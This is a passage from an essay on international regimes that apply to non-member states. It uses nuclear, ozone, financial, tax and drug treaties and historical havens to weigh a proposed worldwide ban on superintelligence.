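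Because of the strikes, the regime also lost much of its knowledge of Iran. The inspectors left at the end of June, Iran suspended cooperation on 2 July, and a September agreement to resume inspections collapsed in November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that a year later Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. According to a joint statement by four Western governments in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, the IAEA had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for about eighteen months, and since February 2026 it had done on-site checks only at the Bushehr power station. A day earlier, Iran, Russia and China had said in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended.

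By then the United States and Iran were at war again. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the fighting, which began on 28 February 2026, hit nuclear facilities too. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both reports can be true if the 2026 strikes were small.

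Iran has so far stayed in the treaty, though many of its politicians no longer see a reason to. Soon after the first strikes, they complained that membership had failed to protect the peaceful nuclear work it promised them, according to TRT World's *To be (nuclear) or not to be*. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In September 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, claimed that American and Israeli actions met that test, according to Report.az's *Iran says US, Israeli actions could justify withdrawal from NPT* (2026). The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, insisted on 1 November that Iran remained a member. But Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, finds that support for withdrawal is spreading well beyond the hardliners. Supporters of withdrawal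 can point to North Korea, which left the treaty, built its bomb and has not been attacked.

The regime has corrected some of its own mistakes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they had been checking. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives it wider access in states that accept it. The opposite mistake, seeing a programme where none existed, was harder to stop. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The inspectors were right, but they had no power over the governments enforcing the rules, and the United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

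The treaty's unequal terms have been even harder to change, because each of the five recognised nuclear powers can block an amendment. In 2017, states that had lost patience with how slowly the five were disarming negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Slave ships

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a closer precedent for attacking a data centre in a country that rejects a ban. In 1839 Parliament authorised the Royal Navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and bring them before British courts, whether or not Portugal agreed. A second Act, in 1845, extended this to Brazilian slave ships. The navy was using force in peacetime for a purpose almost everybody now supports, but its legal grounds were doubtful. In 1817 a British admiralty judge, Lord Stowell, had ruled in the case of a French slaver, *Le Louis*, that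 no state could search another's ships in peacetime without its consent.

Neither Portugal nor Brazil was a complete outsider. Portugal had promised in 1815 to end the slave trade north of the equator, and Brazil had promised in 1826 to end it everywhere. Britain claimed to be enforcing those promises, much as Iran's attackers claimed to be enforcing Iran's.

Portugal gave in fairly quickly, signing a treaty in 1842 that classed slave trading as piracy and let the British search its ships. Brazil held out. By the Foreign Office's estimates, the number of captives landed there rose from about 19,000 in 1845 to about 60,000 in 1848, partly because Britain decided in 1846 to admit slave-grown sugar on easier terms. In June 1850 British warships began entering Brazilian harbours to seize and burn slave ships. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and, unlike its 1831 law, enforced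 it. By 1852 the estimated number of captives landed had fallen below a thousand.

The historian Leslie Bethell gives the British navy most of the credit for ending Brazil's slave trade. Jeffrey Needell, also a historian, puts more weight on Brazilian politics, where a newly strong cabinet had its own reasons to act, including fear of slave revolts. The timing supports Bethell, but a weaker government in Rio might have been unable to meet British demands, however many ships the navy burned.

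Much of the remaining slave trade moved to ships flying the American flag. The United States refused to let the Royal Navy search its ships until 1862, so slave traders bought American papers. When British cruisers stopped American vessels near Cuba in 1858, the United States protested and Britain gave up its claim to a right of search. Britain had searched Portuguese and Brazilian ships without their governments' consent, but it would not risk doing the same to the United States. Traders kept landing captives in Cuba until about 1867.

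The only checks on the navy's campaign came from British institutions. In 1845 men from a captured Brazilian slaver killed the British sailors guarding them, and a jury at Exeter convicted them of murder. Senior judges quashed the convictions because the navy had had no right to hold the ship. But in 1848 a court rejected a Spanish slave dealer's claim against a naval officer who had destroyed his property in West Africa, because the British government had adopted the act as its own. In 1850 the House of Commons defeated a motion that would have led to the patrol's withdrawal, by 232 votes to 154. Britain therefore had independent judges and a legislature that could have ended the campaign, though Brazilians had no vote in it. The people the navy freed had no say, and British officials shipped tens of thousands of them to the West Indies as indentured labourers.

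### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosols. It is the standard example of a regime that brought everyone in without threatening force. The original text, in *Article 4* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Within three years, members were to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those too. UNEP's record of later decisions shows that members extended these measures to further chemicals. They also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, and concluded in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

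In a chapter on the protocol's trade measures, Duncan Brack explains that a non-member could escape the ban and trade as if it had joined, provided it submitted its data and satisfied the members that it was keeping to the limits. The restrictions therefore penalised what a country did more than its refusal to sign. Brack adds that the negotiators later disagreed about the measures' main purpose. Some wanted the widest possible membership, while others worried more about factories moving to countries outside the protocol.

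China and India stayed out at first because rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and poor ones would have to pay more for the substitutes. At London in 1990 the members set up a fund of $160 million over three years to cover developing countries' costs, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined, which everyone understood to mean China and India. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but it is impossible to say how much the money influenced them and how much the trade ban did. South Korea, which also joined in 1992, is better evidence for the ban's effect because it depended heavily on exports of electronics, cars and household appliances. Every state had joined by September 2009, when Timor-Leste ratified.

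Governments lost little they cared about by giving up CFCs. The chemicals made up a tiny share of any economy, no army depended on them, and companies such as DuPont wanted to sell the replacements.

Universal membership still left room for cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, traced much of the CFC-11 to foam factories in China, and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan pointed to the same part of the country. The Chinese authorities then cracked down and emissions fell. The regime had no police inside China, but the polluted air drifted across borders, and Beijing could not silence scientists and campaigners abroad.

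The members have also corrected the protocol many times. The first limits were much too weak, since they would only have halved CFC consumption by the end of the century. Article 6 requires the members to reassess the controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. They can then tighten or loosen the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, which it calls an adjustment. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing members and the rest. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it.

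LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes that adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The members used these two routes to agree to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and then to bring the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Later they found that the hydrofluorocarbons that had replaced CFCs in many uses were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 they agreed to an amendment to cut those too.

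The same flexibility has also helped powerful countries. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide for strawberry and tomato fields, in 2005. The United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 use. Other countries got smaller exemptions.

### Financial havens

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, dealt with outsiders by publishing their names. According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, it examined 47 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001 and blacklisted 23, none of them members. Banks in member states had to scrutinize business from listed places more closely, which made transactions slower and more expensive. Members took harsher measures against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Nauru, a Pacific island of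 about ten thousand people, had licensed hundreds of banks that existed only on paper, and it abolished them. By October 2006 every listed place had changed its laws enough to be taken off the list.

Russia went on the list in 2000, came off it in 2002 and became a member in 2003. Most of the other listed states adopted the body's standards but never became members.

The FATF treated its own members more leniently. Its 2006 review of the United States found that the country failed the standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but no blacklisting followed. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the laxest. The blacklist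 had tightened checks in outside states while leaving weaker ones in the countries that drew it up. Congress passed a law to create a register of owners in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it.

The International Monetary Fund did more than the listed countries to end this first blacklist. In 2002 its board, which represents even the smallest member states, agreed to help assess countries against the FATF's standards if the FATF suspended new rounds of listing. The FATF resumed listing a few years later, but under a procedure that also covers its own members. Turkey and South Africa, both members, have since been listed.

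The global minimum tax affects outsiders without requiring them to do anything. Over 135 states agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they operate. Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside some deductions, France may collect the missing €10 million. If the parent company's government declines to collect it, other countries where the group operates can do so. The haven is still legally free to set its own rate, but a low rate no longer attracts the group, and another country collects the difference. The haven therefore has a reason to collect the €10 million itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent in 2025.

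The United States was harder to deal with. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* recounts that Donald Trump withdrew the country from the agreement by executive order in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-up tax to American companies. Congress drafted a "revenge tax" on foreign companies and investors. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt multinationals with an American parent company, and Congress dropped the tax. The Independent's *US-based multinational companies will be exempt from global tax deal* reports that nearly 150 countries accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026. Bessent, the treasury secretary, called this a victory over "extraterritorial overreach".

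Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* explains that an American group can treat its top-up tax as zero both in its parent's country and everywhere else, on the ground that American law already taxes foreign profits enough. The group must still pay if Bermuda itself charges it 15 per cent, but if a haven doesn't charge that tax, no other foreign government may collect the difference. Only the United States qualified at the start of 2026. Other countries may apply, and the members will reassess the arrangement by 2029, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

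Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, told The Independent in January that the deal put nearly a decade of progress at risk. By September, she was saying in the International Bar Association's article that it "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. Her later judgment looks fairer, though havens that host mainly American groups now have less reason to keep charging them. Americans who had always considered the tax an overreach could regard the exemption as a correction from outside. Bermuda could also have called the tax an overreach in 2021, but unlike the United States, it had no revenge tax to threaten other countries with.

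### Coca and cannabis

Nearly every state belongs to the UN drug conventions, which began with the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs in 1961. The Single Convention also limits supplies to the few states that don't. A board in Vienna estimates how much morphine and other controlled medicine each country needs, whether or not it has joined, and members may not export more than the estimate to any country. The United States has applied harsher pressure. Since 1986 it has published a yearly list of countries that it judges to have failed in drug control and that may lose American aid.

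The 1961 convention placed coca leaf in the same schedule as cocaine and required an end to coca chewing within 25 years, as WOLA's *Coca Chronicles* recounts. Indigenous people in the Andes have chewed the leaf for thousands of years, and its effect is roughly comparable to that of coffee. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026), a critical account by a researcher at the Transnational Institute, blames the World Health Organization (WHO), saying its experts in the 1950s relied on biased data and racist arguments. By 1995 a three-year WHO study had found no negative health effects from traditional use. Jelsma writes that the WHO never published the study because the United States threatened to cut its funding.

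Bolivia first tried to amend the convention. In 2009 it proposed deleting the ban on chewing coca leaf, but objections from eighteen governments, including the United States, blocked the amendment. In June 2011 Bolivia gave notice that it would leave the following January, and it then applied to rejoin with a reservation allowing traditional use of the leaf on its own territory. Under the convention, such a reservation stands unless a third of the members object within a year, which at the time meant 62 states. Only fifteen objected, though they included the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, and Bolivia had rejoined by February 2013.

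This manoeuvre depended on a usable right to leave the treaty and a rule that let a reservation through unless many members opposed it. The drafters could easily have left out either one. It also helped that Bolivians could grow the leaf at home and chew it without anyone else's permission. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would make a member give up its large computing clusters before leaving.

Uruguay legalised cannabis in 2013 and Canada in 2018 without leaving the convention, which limits the drug to medical and scientific use. Canada's foreign minister admitted to a Senate committee that her country would be in breach. The Vienna board protested, but no treaty sanctions followed. Several American states had legalised cannabis by then, so the United States was poorly placed to lead a campaign against the two countries. But American law forbids banks to handle drug money, and American banks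 would have stopped dealing with Uruguayan banks that served pharmacies selling legal cannabis. In 2017 the Uruguayan banks closed those pharmacies' accounts, even though the pharmacies had obeyed Uruguayan law and no one was prepared to enforce the treaty against them.

The official rules loosened slightly afterwards. In 2020 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the schedule for the most dangerous drugs of least medical value, while keeping it under general control. It is unclear how much the legalising countries influenced the vote, because the WHO had recommended the change on medical grounds. But those countries had given other governments a working example of legalisation, with data on use, crime and health that debate in the commission could not have produced.

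Coca leaf, by contrast, has kept its classification. Bolivia, with Colombia's support, asked for a new WHO review in 2023. The outside academics who surveyed the evidence found no meaningful harm to public health from the leaf. But in late 2025 the WHO's expert committee recommended leaving the classification unchanged, mainly because people can so easily turn the leaf into cocaine. Because the recommendation proposed no change, the commission did not need to vote on it in March 2026 (WHO, 2026).

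Jelsma objects that other articles of the drug treaties already restrict coca growing and would have remained in force. He also notes that none of the fourteen experts came from the Andes, and that the cocaine market had grown despite coca's strict classification. The last point is his weakest, because the market might have grown faster without that classification. The treaty's text also supports the committee, since the 1961 convention allows control of a harmless substance if it can be converted into a dangerous one. The WHO maintains that countries can still protect traditional uses under national law, but Bolivia had to leave the convention and rejoin it to do that safely.

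Bolivia's reservation may have contributed to its record coca crop, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Farmers grew 36,400 hectares of coca in 2025, up 7 per cent in a year and 14,400 more than Bolivian law allows, according to UN figures in Diario Libre's *Los cultivos de hoja de coca en Bolivia se incrementaron* (2026). *Record Coca Crops in Bolivia Feed a Growing Global Cocaine Demand* (Vicent Fernández, 2026) links the record crop to rising cocaine production. However, UN surveys show that cultivation fell to around 20,000 hectares in the two years after Bolivia rejoined, and the authorities cleared 77 per cent less coca in 2025 than in 2024. Colombia has no such reservation and grows several times as much.

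### What closed the gaps

The trade ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, backed by funding, and the financial blacklist came closest to closing every gap. In both, the members controlled a market that outsiders needed far more than they needed the forbidden activity. The minimum tax worked on havens for a similar reason. Denying nuclear exports slowed India and Pakistan but did not stop them, because they thought the bomb was essential to their survival and could learn to make what they were denied. Scher and colleagues are therefore probably right about most countries. But a government that wanted superintelligence for its security would behave more like Pakistan than like South Korea when it gave up CFCs, though advanced chips are harder to make at home than centrifuges.

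Force has a mixed record. The Royal Navy ended the slave trade to Brazil, but this took five years and required entering Brazil's harbours, and traders who could pay to sail under an American flag kept operating. The bombing of Iran damaged its nuclear plants but left inspectors unable to say where the uranium was.

Great powers escaped the rules in nearly every case. The nuclear treaty's text exempts five of them, the United States negotiated its way out of the minimum tax, and the Royal Navy left American ships alone because it feared a war. The regimes could survive this because each was still useful without those powers. The minimum tax, for example, still raises revenue from groups that aren't American. But on MIRI's premises, a ban on superintelligence would be worthless if it missed American companies. MIRI's draft therefore has to bind the United States and China from the first day,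 and it gets their consent partly by putting them in charge of judging everyone else.

The Montreal Protocol, which nobody has had to flee, is good evidence that a rule can apply in every country without doing much harm to freedom. The banned chemicals have precise formulas, substitutes soon became available, and people independent of any government could check with their own instruments whether the ozone layer was recovering. The drug conventions also began as a list of substances. But coca and cannabis had millions of growers and users, and governments enforced the list by sending police and soldiers into their fields and homes. When the science changed, the most useful evidence about relaxing the rules came from countries that had already broken them.

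Very few people could build superintelligence, so a ban on it would resemble the ozone rules in that respect. It would be more like the drug conventions in that the raw materials have countless ordinary uses, and finding out whether the ban was still needed might mean going some way towards building what it forbids.

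## What places beyond a government's reach have done to correct its mistakes

Besides setting an example, as the countries that legalised cannabis did, places beyond a government's reach have corrected its mistakes in at least three other ways. They have sheltered people and work it had banned, drawn away so many of its people or so much of its money that it had to change, and threatened it. Each of these requires something different of the outside place, and any of them can do harm as well as good.

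### Shelter for people and forbidden work

In June 1633 the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo for defending the view that the earth moves, confined him, and banned everything he had written or might write. Five years later a printer in Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic, published his *Two New Sciences*, a founding work of modern mechanics. Galileo never left Italy, and he claimed to be surprised that the manuscript had got out.

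The Church kept the *Dialogue*, the book that had led to Galileo's trial, on its list of forbidden books until 1835. By then astronomers had ignored the ban for well over a century. The printer in Leiden helped stop Rome's mistake from spreading to everyone else, though he did little to change minds in Rome.

Exiles sometimes came home and brought about further change. John Locke fled England for the Dutch Republic in 1683, when Charles II's government was arresting his political friends. Two years later an English envoy asked the Dutch to hand over dozens of people, including Locke, who hid under a false name until the danger passed. William of Orange, the Dutch stadtholder, invaded England in 1688 and took the throne from James II. Locke sailed home a few months later and published his arguments for religious toleration and for the right to resist a tyrant.

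Most refugees did not have to go so far. In *Divided into progress!* (2026), the economist Matías Cabello mapped where Jews born in Portugal, Italy and Germany between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries ended up. Many of those from Italy and Germany stayed among the Italian or German states, where a short journey could bring them under another ruler. Portuguese Jews had no such refuge nearby, because Spain had expelled its Jews in 1492.

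A ruler who could not close foreign refuges could still try to keep his subjects away from them. In 1559 Philip II forbade Castilians to study abroad, and Cabello notes that the ban was extended to Aragon in 1568.

The havens could be intolerant too. René Descartes was living in the Dutch Republic when he heard about Galileo's trial, but he still withheld a book that described the earth as moving. In the 1640s the University of Utrecht condemned his philosophy and the city's magistrates began proceedings against him. He escaped with the help of the French ambassador, so he owed his safety partly to the country he had left.

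### East and West Germany

East and West Germany came close to a controlled experiment in government. They began in 1949 with the same language, the same recent history and many of the same families. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union took much of the East's industry as reparations while the West received American aid. But those early differences mattered less each decade, and by 1989 an East German worker produced perhaps half as much as a West German one, or less.

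Most East Germans could see the difference on television every evening. Shortly before their state's fortieth anniversary, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that West German broadcasts had made them sceptical of their own media.

It is less clear that the broadcasts made East Germans rebellious. Western signals did not reach the area around Dresden, so the political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller could compare viewers with non-viewers in surveys from the late 1980s. Their 2009 paper *Opium for the Masses* found that people who could watch West German television were more content with life under the East German regime, probably because the programs entertained them.

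The comparison had its largest effect once East Germans could act on it. Many of the dissidents who led the protests of 1989 wanted a reformed socialist state, but in March 1990 voters preferred a coalition that promised rapid unification with West Germany, whose system they had been watching for decades.

### When people and money leave

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) examines what happens to governments when discontented people can leave (exit) as well as complain (voice). Several eighteenth-century writers had hoped that exit would restrain rulers. Montesquieu thought the bill of exchange, a paper order to pay, had made kings wiser because merchants could use it to send money abroad without a trace, so seizing fortunes no longer worked. Turgot, a former French finance minister, hoped in 1778 that the chance to emigrate to America would force European governments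 to be just.

Ireland behaved roughly as Turgot hoped. In the late 1950s about 15 in every thousand Irish people emigrated each year, mostly to Britain. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the government adopted an economic development plan without opposition. Fewer people left in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open how much of this was due to the plan and how much to Britain's own economic troubles. East Germany also lost many people to emigration in the 1950s, but it responded by building the Berlin Wall in 1961.

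Letting people leave can also help a bad government, because those most eager to go are often its critics. Time's *East Germany*, a 1970s report, describes the regime selling about a thousand political prisoners a year to West Germany for up to $28,000 each. West Germany was sheltering the regime's opponents, but it was also paying the regime to get rid of them.

*Exit and Voice*, an economic study of Germany after the failed revolutions of 1848, suggests that losing liberals to emigration can damage a place for generations. More than a million Germans left for the United States within five years. The study finds that places with an emigration rate one standard deviation higher in that period had a Nazi vote 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher some eighty years later. Earlier and later waves of emigration, which were mainly economic, show no such pattern. This makes it more plausible that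 the loss of liberals mattered, but a lot else happened to these places over those eighty years.

*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) tested whether East Germany gained by letting its critics leave. In 1983 the regime, which badly needed Western loans, allowed people with relatives abroad to apply to emigrate, and about 65,200 more people than usual left over the next two years. The study used state crime records from before and after to compare counties that lost many people in 1984 with counties that lost few. Ordinary crime fell by about 9 per cent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, which fits the idea that the regime had got rid of some troublemakers. But political crime rose by 43 per cent, almost entirely because more people tried to cross the border illegally.

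The emigrants had given friends and relatives a contact in the West, and had shown them that defying the authorities could win a permit. An internal government report estimated that each permitted departure led to one or two new applicants. The regime chose who could leave, so departures were not random, but ordinary crime and border crime had followed similar trends in both groups of counties before 1984, which makes the result more credible.

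In 1989 some East Germans fled while others protested. Hirschman's earlier work had mostly treated exit (leaving) and voice (protest) as alternatives, since people who leave are not there to protest. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) concluded that this time the two had combined to bring down the government. Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria from September, and tens of thousands did. In Leipzig some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to leave, and others chanted that they were staying, which sounded to the authorities like a threat. About 70,000 people marched there on 9 October without the police shooting, and the Wall opened a month later.

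Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, also attributes the collapse mainly to the interaction of flight and protest, and *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* singles out the same two causes. Flight and protest both depended on Moscow. Soviet troops had crushed an East German rising in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. Although West Germany was next door, the Wall held for 28 years, until another member of the Soviet bloc stopped guarding its part of the frontier.

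People can move their money abroad more easily than they can move themselves, and they often do it for worse reasons. Hirschman observed that owners move capital to escape taxes on the rich as readily as to escape tyrants, and that the threat of capital flight can stop a poor country from reforming. He suspected that the largest capitalist countries had repaired their worst faults partly because their rich had nowhere better to go and so had to argue and make concessions.

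This is a serious point in favour of a regime with no refuge outside it, because people have more reason to improve a place they cannot leave. But Hirschman was describing capitalists who could lobby a legislature and buy newspapers. East Germans could not leave after 1961 either, and for most of the next three decades this gave them very little say in how they were governed.

### Japan after 1853

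Japan is the usual example of a state that gave up a weapon and later had to readopt it. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, recount that the Tokugawa shoguns largely eliminated firearms and that a social order dominated by samurai lasted more than 200 years. Historians have since qualified the story, noting that villagers kept plenty of guns for hunting and for scaring animals off crops, and that lords kept them in their armouries. But the country was at peace and almost closed to foreigners, so there was little reason to improve the guns.

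In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. By 1858 Japan had signed treaties that limited its control over its own tariffs and exempted Western residents from its courts. British ships bombarded the city of Kagoshima in 1863, and a Western fleet attacked the domain of Chōshū a year later. The two domains that had been attacked responded by buying modern rifles, and they helped overthrow the shogun in 1868. The new government opened a railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's privileged place in war.

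This corrected a real weakness, and many Japanese preferred a country with schools and railways to one ruled by a hereditary warrior class. But the Americans had not come to improve Japanese government, and two centuries without a major war were hardly a mistake. In 1876 Japan used gunboats to force an unequal treaty on Korea, much as Perry had done to Japan. Outside pressure harms weak states whether or not the policies that made them weak were wise.

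Clarke and Whittlestone use the case to argue that competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice. Supporters of a worldwide ban on superintelligence could cite it as a reason to cover every country. If no foreign fleet had been able to reach Japan, it could have kept its restrictions on guns indefinitely. But the same isolation would have preserved all the shoguns' other decisions, including their bans on Christianity and on leaving the country.

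### How strong the outsider has to be

Very small places can provide shelter and a basis for comparison. Sixteenth-century Geneva took in Protestants from all over France when it had fewer than 25,000 inhabitants. New Zealand had about 700,000 people in 1893, when it became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Campaigners elsewhere could then point to a place where the predicted disasters had not happened. Bolivia's coca law also did not require a strong army.

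A small haven needs its larger neighbours to leave it alone. Geneva survived partly because Bern and France did not want the Duke of Savoy to have it. If all three had belonged to one league and agreed to suppress heretics, Geneva's walls would not have protected it for long.

An outside country can change a government by drawing people away only if it can house and employ them. West Germany had more than three times East Germany's population and treated East Germans as its own citizens. Several small countries might manage this together, and even a tiny one can take in money, as Nauru did through banks that existed only on paper. Threatening a great power takes something close to another great power. The Dutch could invade England in 1688 because they had one of the best navies in Europe and many powerful people in England wanted them to come.

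Under the MIRI draft, a non-member would probably lose these functions in roughly the reverse order as its chips aged. It would lose the power to pressure members first, and the ability to shelter their dissidents much later. It could still show how a country fares without AI inspectors, but it could not test whether superintelligence is safe, because the members would bomb any attempt to do so.

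One reason to treat that experiment differently is that people elsewhere can learn from a failure only if they survive it, and on MIRI's premises nobody would survive this one. East Germany's failure was visible from West Germany but did not ruin it, and if women's suffrage had gone badly in New Zealand, the damage would have stayed there.

### Whether division made Europe inventive

The cases so far concern particular rulers, but an older argument holds that Europe as a whole became inventive because nobody ruled all of it. Gibbon and Kant each made some version of this argument, and David Hume had already applied it to reputation as well as power in *Of the rise and progress of the arts and sciences* (1742). Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022) quotes the passage in which he praises small states for "stopping the progress of authority as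 well as that of power". A famous thinker can silence doubt as effectively as a king can, but neighbouring nations are too jealous of each other to accept a foreigner's authority without argument.

Hume's example was Descartes. French thinkers had enthusiastically adopted his physics, and foreigners found its faults. Scholars outside England, in turn, examined Newton's theory most severely. Neither case involved a ban. If Hume was right, a regime that persecuted no one could still preserve an error, simply because all its experts had trained together and respected the same people.

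The economic historian Joel Mokyr gave the argument its fullest modern form in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). He describes a Europe divided among many rulers but joined by a single intellectual community, the Republic of Letters, whose members exchanged books and letters across borders. Rulers competed for famous scholars. If one ruler suppressed a new idea, its author could move and still reach readers everywhere. Mokyr's theory therefore depends on both political division and intellectual exchange. If nobody abroad would publish or teach a country's scientists, that country could shelter a good idea but do little to spread it.

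Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the Roman Empire contributed most to the modern world by falling and never being restored. Unlike other regions, Europe did not keep rebuilding large empires after the old ones collapsed. Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle* quotes Scheidel's view that "fragmentation generated diversity, competition, and innovation". Scheidel adds that this fragmented system was also stable enough to preserve what worked.

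Cabello tested the idea on European cities from 1100 to 1900. For each city and decade, he used sources such as Wikidata to estimate the number of notable intellectuals and artists per head, in some versions weighting them by the length of their Wikipedia pages. He measured political division within distances of 100 to 500 kilometres as 1 minus the sum of each state's squared share. The score is 0 if one state controls the whole area and 0.75 if four states have equal shares (1 − 4 × (1/4)²).

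He then tested whether this score predicted a city's later creativity, allowing for its earlier creativity, population, location, language and country. Cities in more divided areas later had more universities and more religious variety. Their creative populations grew faster in times of religious peace and shrank less in times of conflict. Cabello credits competition for the faster growth, and thinks persecution did less harm because the people targeted could move away.

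Cabello also uses something close to a natural experiment. Between 1506 and 1519, Charles V inherited Spain, the Low Countries, much of Italy and the Austrian lands through an unplanned series of marriages and early deaths, and he was then elected Holy Roman Emperor. A slowdown in creativity followed, which Cabello attributes to religious conflict. But the Reformation began in 1517, so the effect of the larger empire is hard to separate from that of the religious split.

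These conference results from January 2026 have weaknesses. The number and length of Wikipedia pages reflect whom people remember now, which may favour places with good archives. In some of his checks, the link holds for the wider system of states but not for division close to the city. Still, the evidence is better than a simple contrast between Europe and China, because it compares European cities with each other over eight centuries. He also found that the benefits of division persisted after states merged, because the universities and religious minorities remained, which is mildly reassuring about unification.

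Division alone was clearly not enough. In a VoxEU column, Mokyr notes that the Indian subcontinent was also divided for long periods without producing an industrial revolution. *Activation and Alignment* (2026) treats divided jurisdiction as only one of several conditions that happened to come together at particular places in early modern Europe, and rejects the idea of European destiny. *Creative clusters, political fragmentation and cultural heterogeneity* (Simonton, 2004) is part of a collection that looks for the benefits of division in Asian history, because earlier writers had tended to assume that only Europe benefited. On the whole, the evidence suggests that division helped where scholars could move and correspond. It does not show how much division was necessary, and Europe had far more than anyone would need to protect a dissident.

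### What division cost

Broadstreet's *Tilly Goes to Church* says Europe had up to 500 independent states around 1500, and describes the standard view that their rulers fought constantly and taxed their subjects to pay for it. Doucette (2024) traces part of central Europe's division to the death of Emperor Frederick II in 1250, and calls the continuous warfare a result of it. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire, the most divided part of the continent. Studies of Europe's inventiveness may well understate the harm from these wars, because dead scholars and burned libraries are hard to count.

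Havens also protect people who deserve to be caught. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, lived in Argentina for ten years until Israeli agents kidnapped him in 1960. East Germany gave new names and jobs to ten members of the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, and the police found them only in 1990, as the state was being dissolved.

People can take forbidden work abroad as easily as forbidden books. Between 1946 and 1948, American government doctors deliberately exposed about 1,300 Guatemalan prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to venereal diseases, which would have been much harder to do at home. For rules meant to prevent dangerous AI research, these doctors are as relevant a precedent as the printer in Leiden.

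Independent states can also make the same mistake. Indiana passed a law for the compulsory sterilisation of people it considered unfit in 1907, and some thirty American states eventually followed. Denmark legalised sterilisation on such grounds in 1929, Germany in 1933, and Sweden and Norway in 1934. No treaty required these laws, but the countries' experts read the same journals and attended the same congresses, and the Germans borrowed from American models. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people by 1975, many of them under pressure. The British House of Commons rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931 and the Netherlands never passed such a law, but the other countries did not follow their example for decades.

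One advantage of separate states is that they can abandon a shared mistake at different times. In the late 1920s most trading nations tied their currencies to gold, which made the Depression worse by limiting how they could respond. Britain left the gold standard in 1931, while France stayed on it until 1936. In 1985 the economists Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared ten European countries and found that those that had devalued most by 1935 had generally recovered more of their industrial output. If all ten had needed to vote on leaving together, they might have waited for France, and this comparison would not have been possible.

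### Arendt and the people no state would take

Hannah Arendt, a German Jewish philosopher who fled in 1933 and remained stateless until 1951, wrote about what happens when many separate states provide no refuge. In chapter 9 of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she observed that people had often lost their homes before, but refugees between the wars faced a new problem, "the impossibility of finding a new one". There was plenty of land, but states now controlled all of it and had agreed which people were citizens of which state. A person expelled by one state had no standing in any other. Arendt argued that losing one's home and political status could mean "expulsion from humanity altogether" only once humanity was completely organised.

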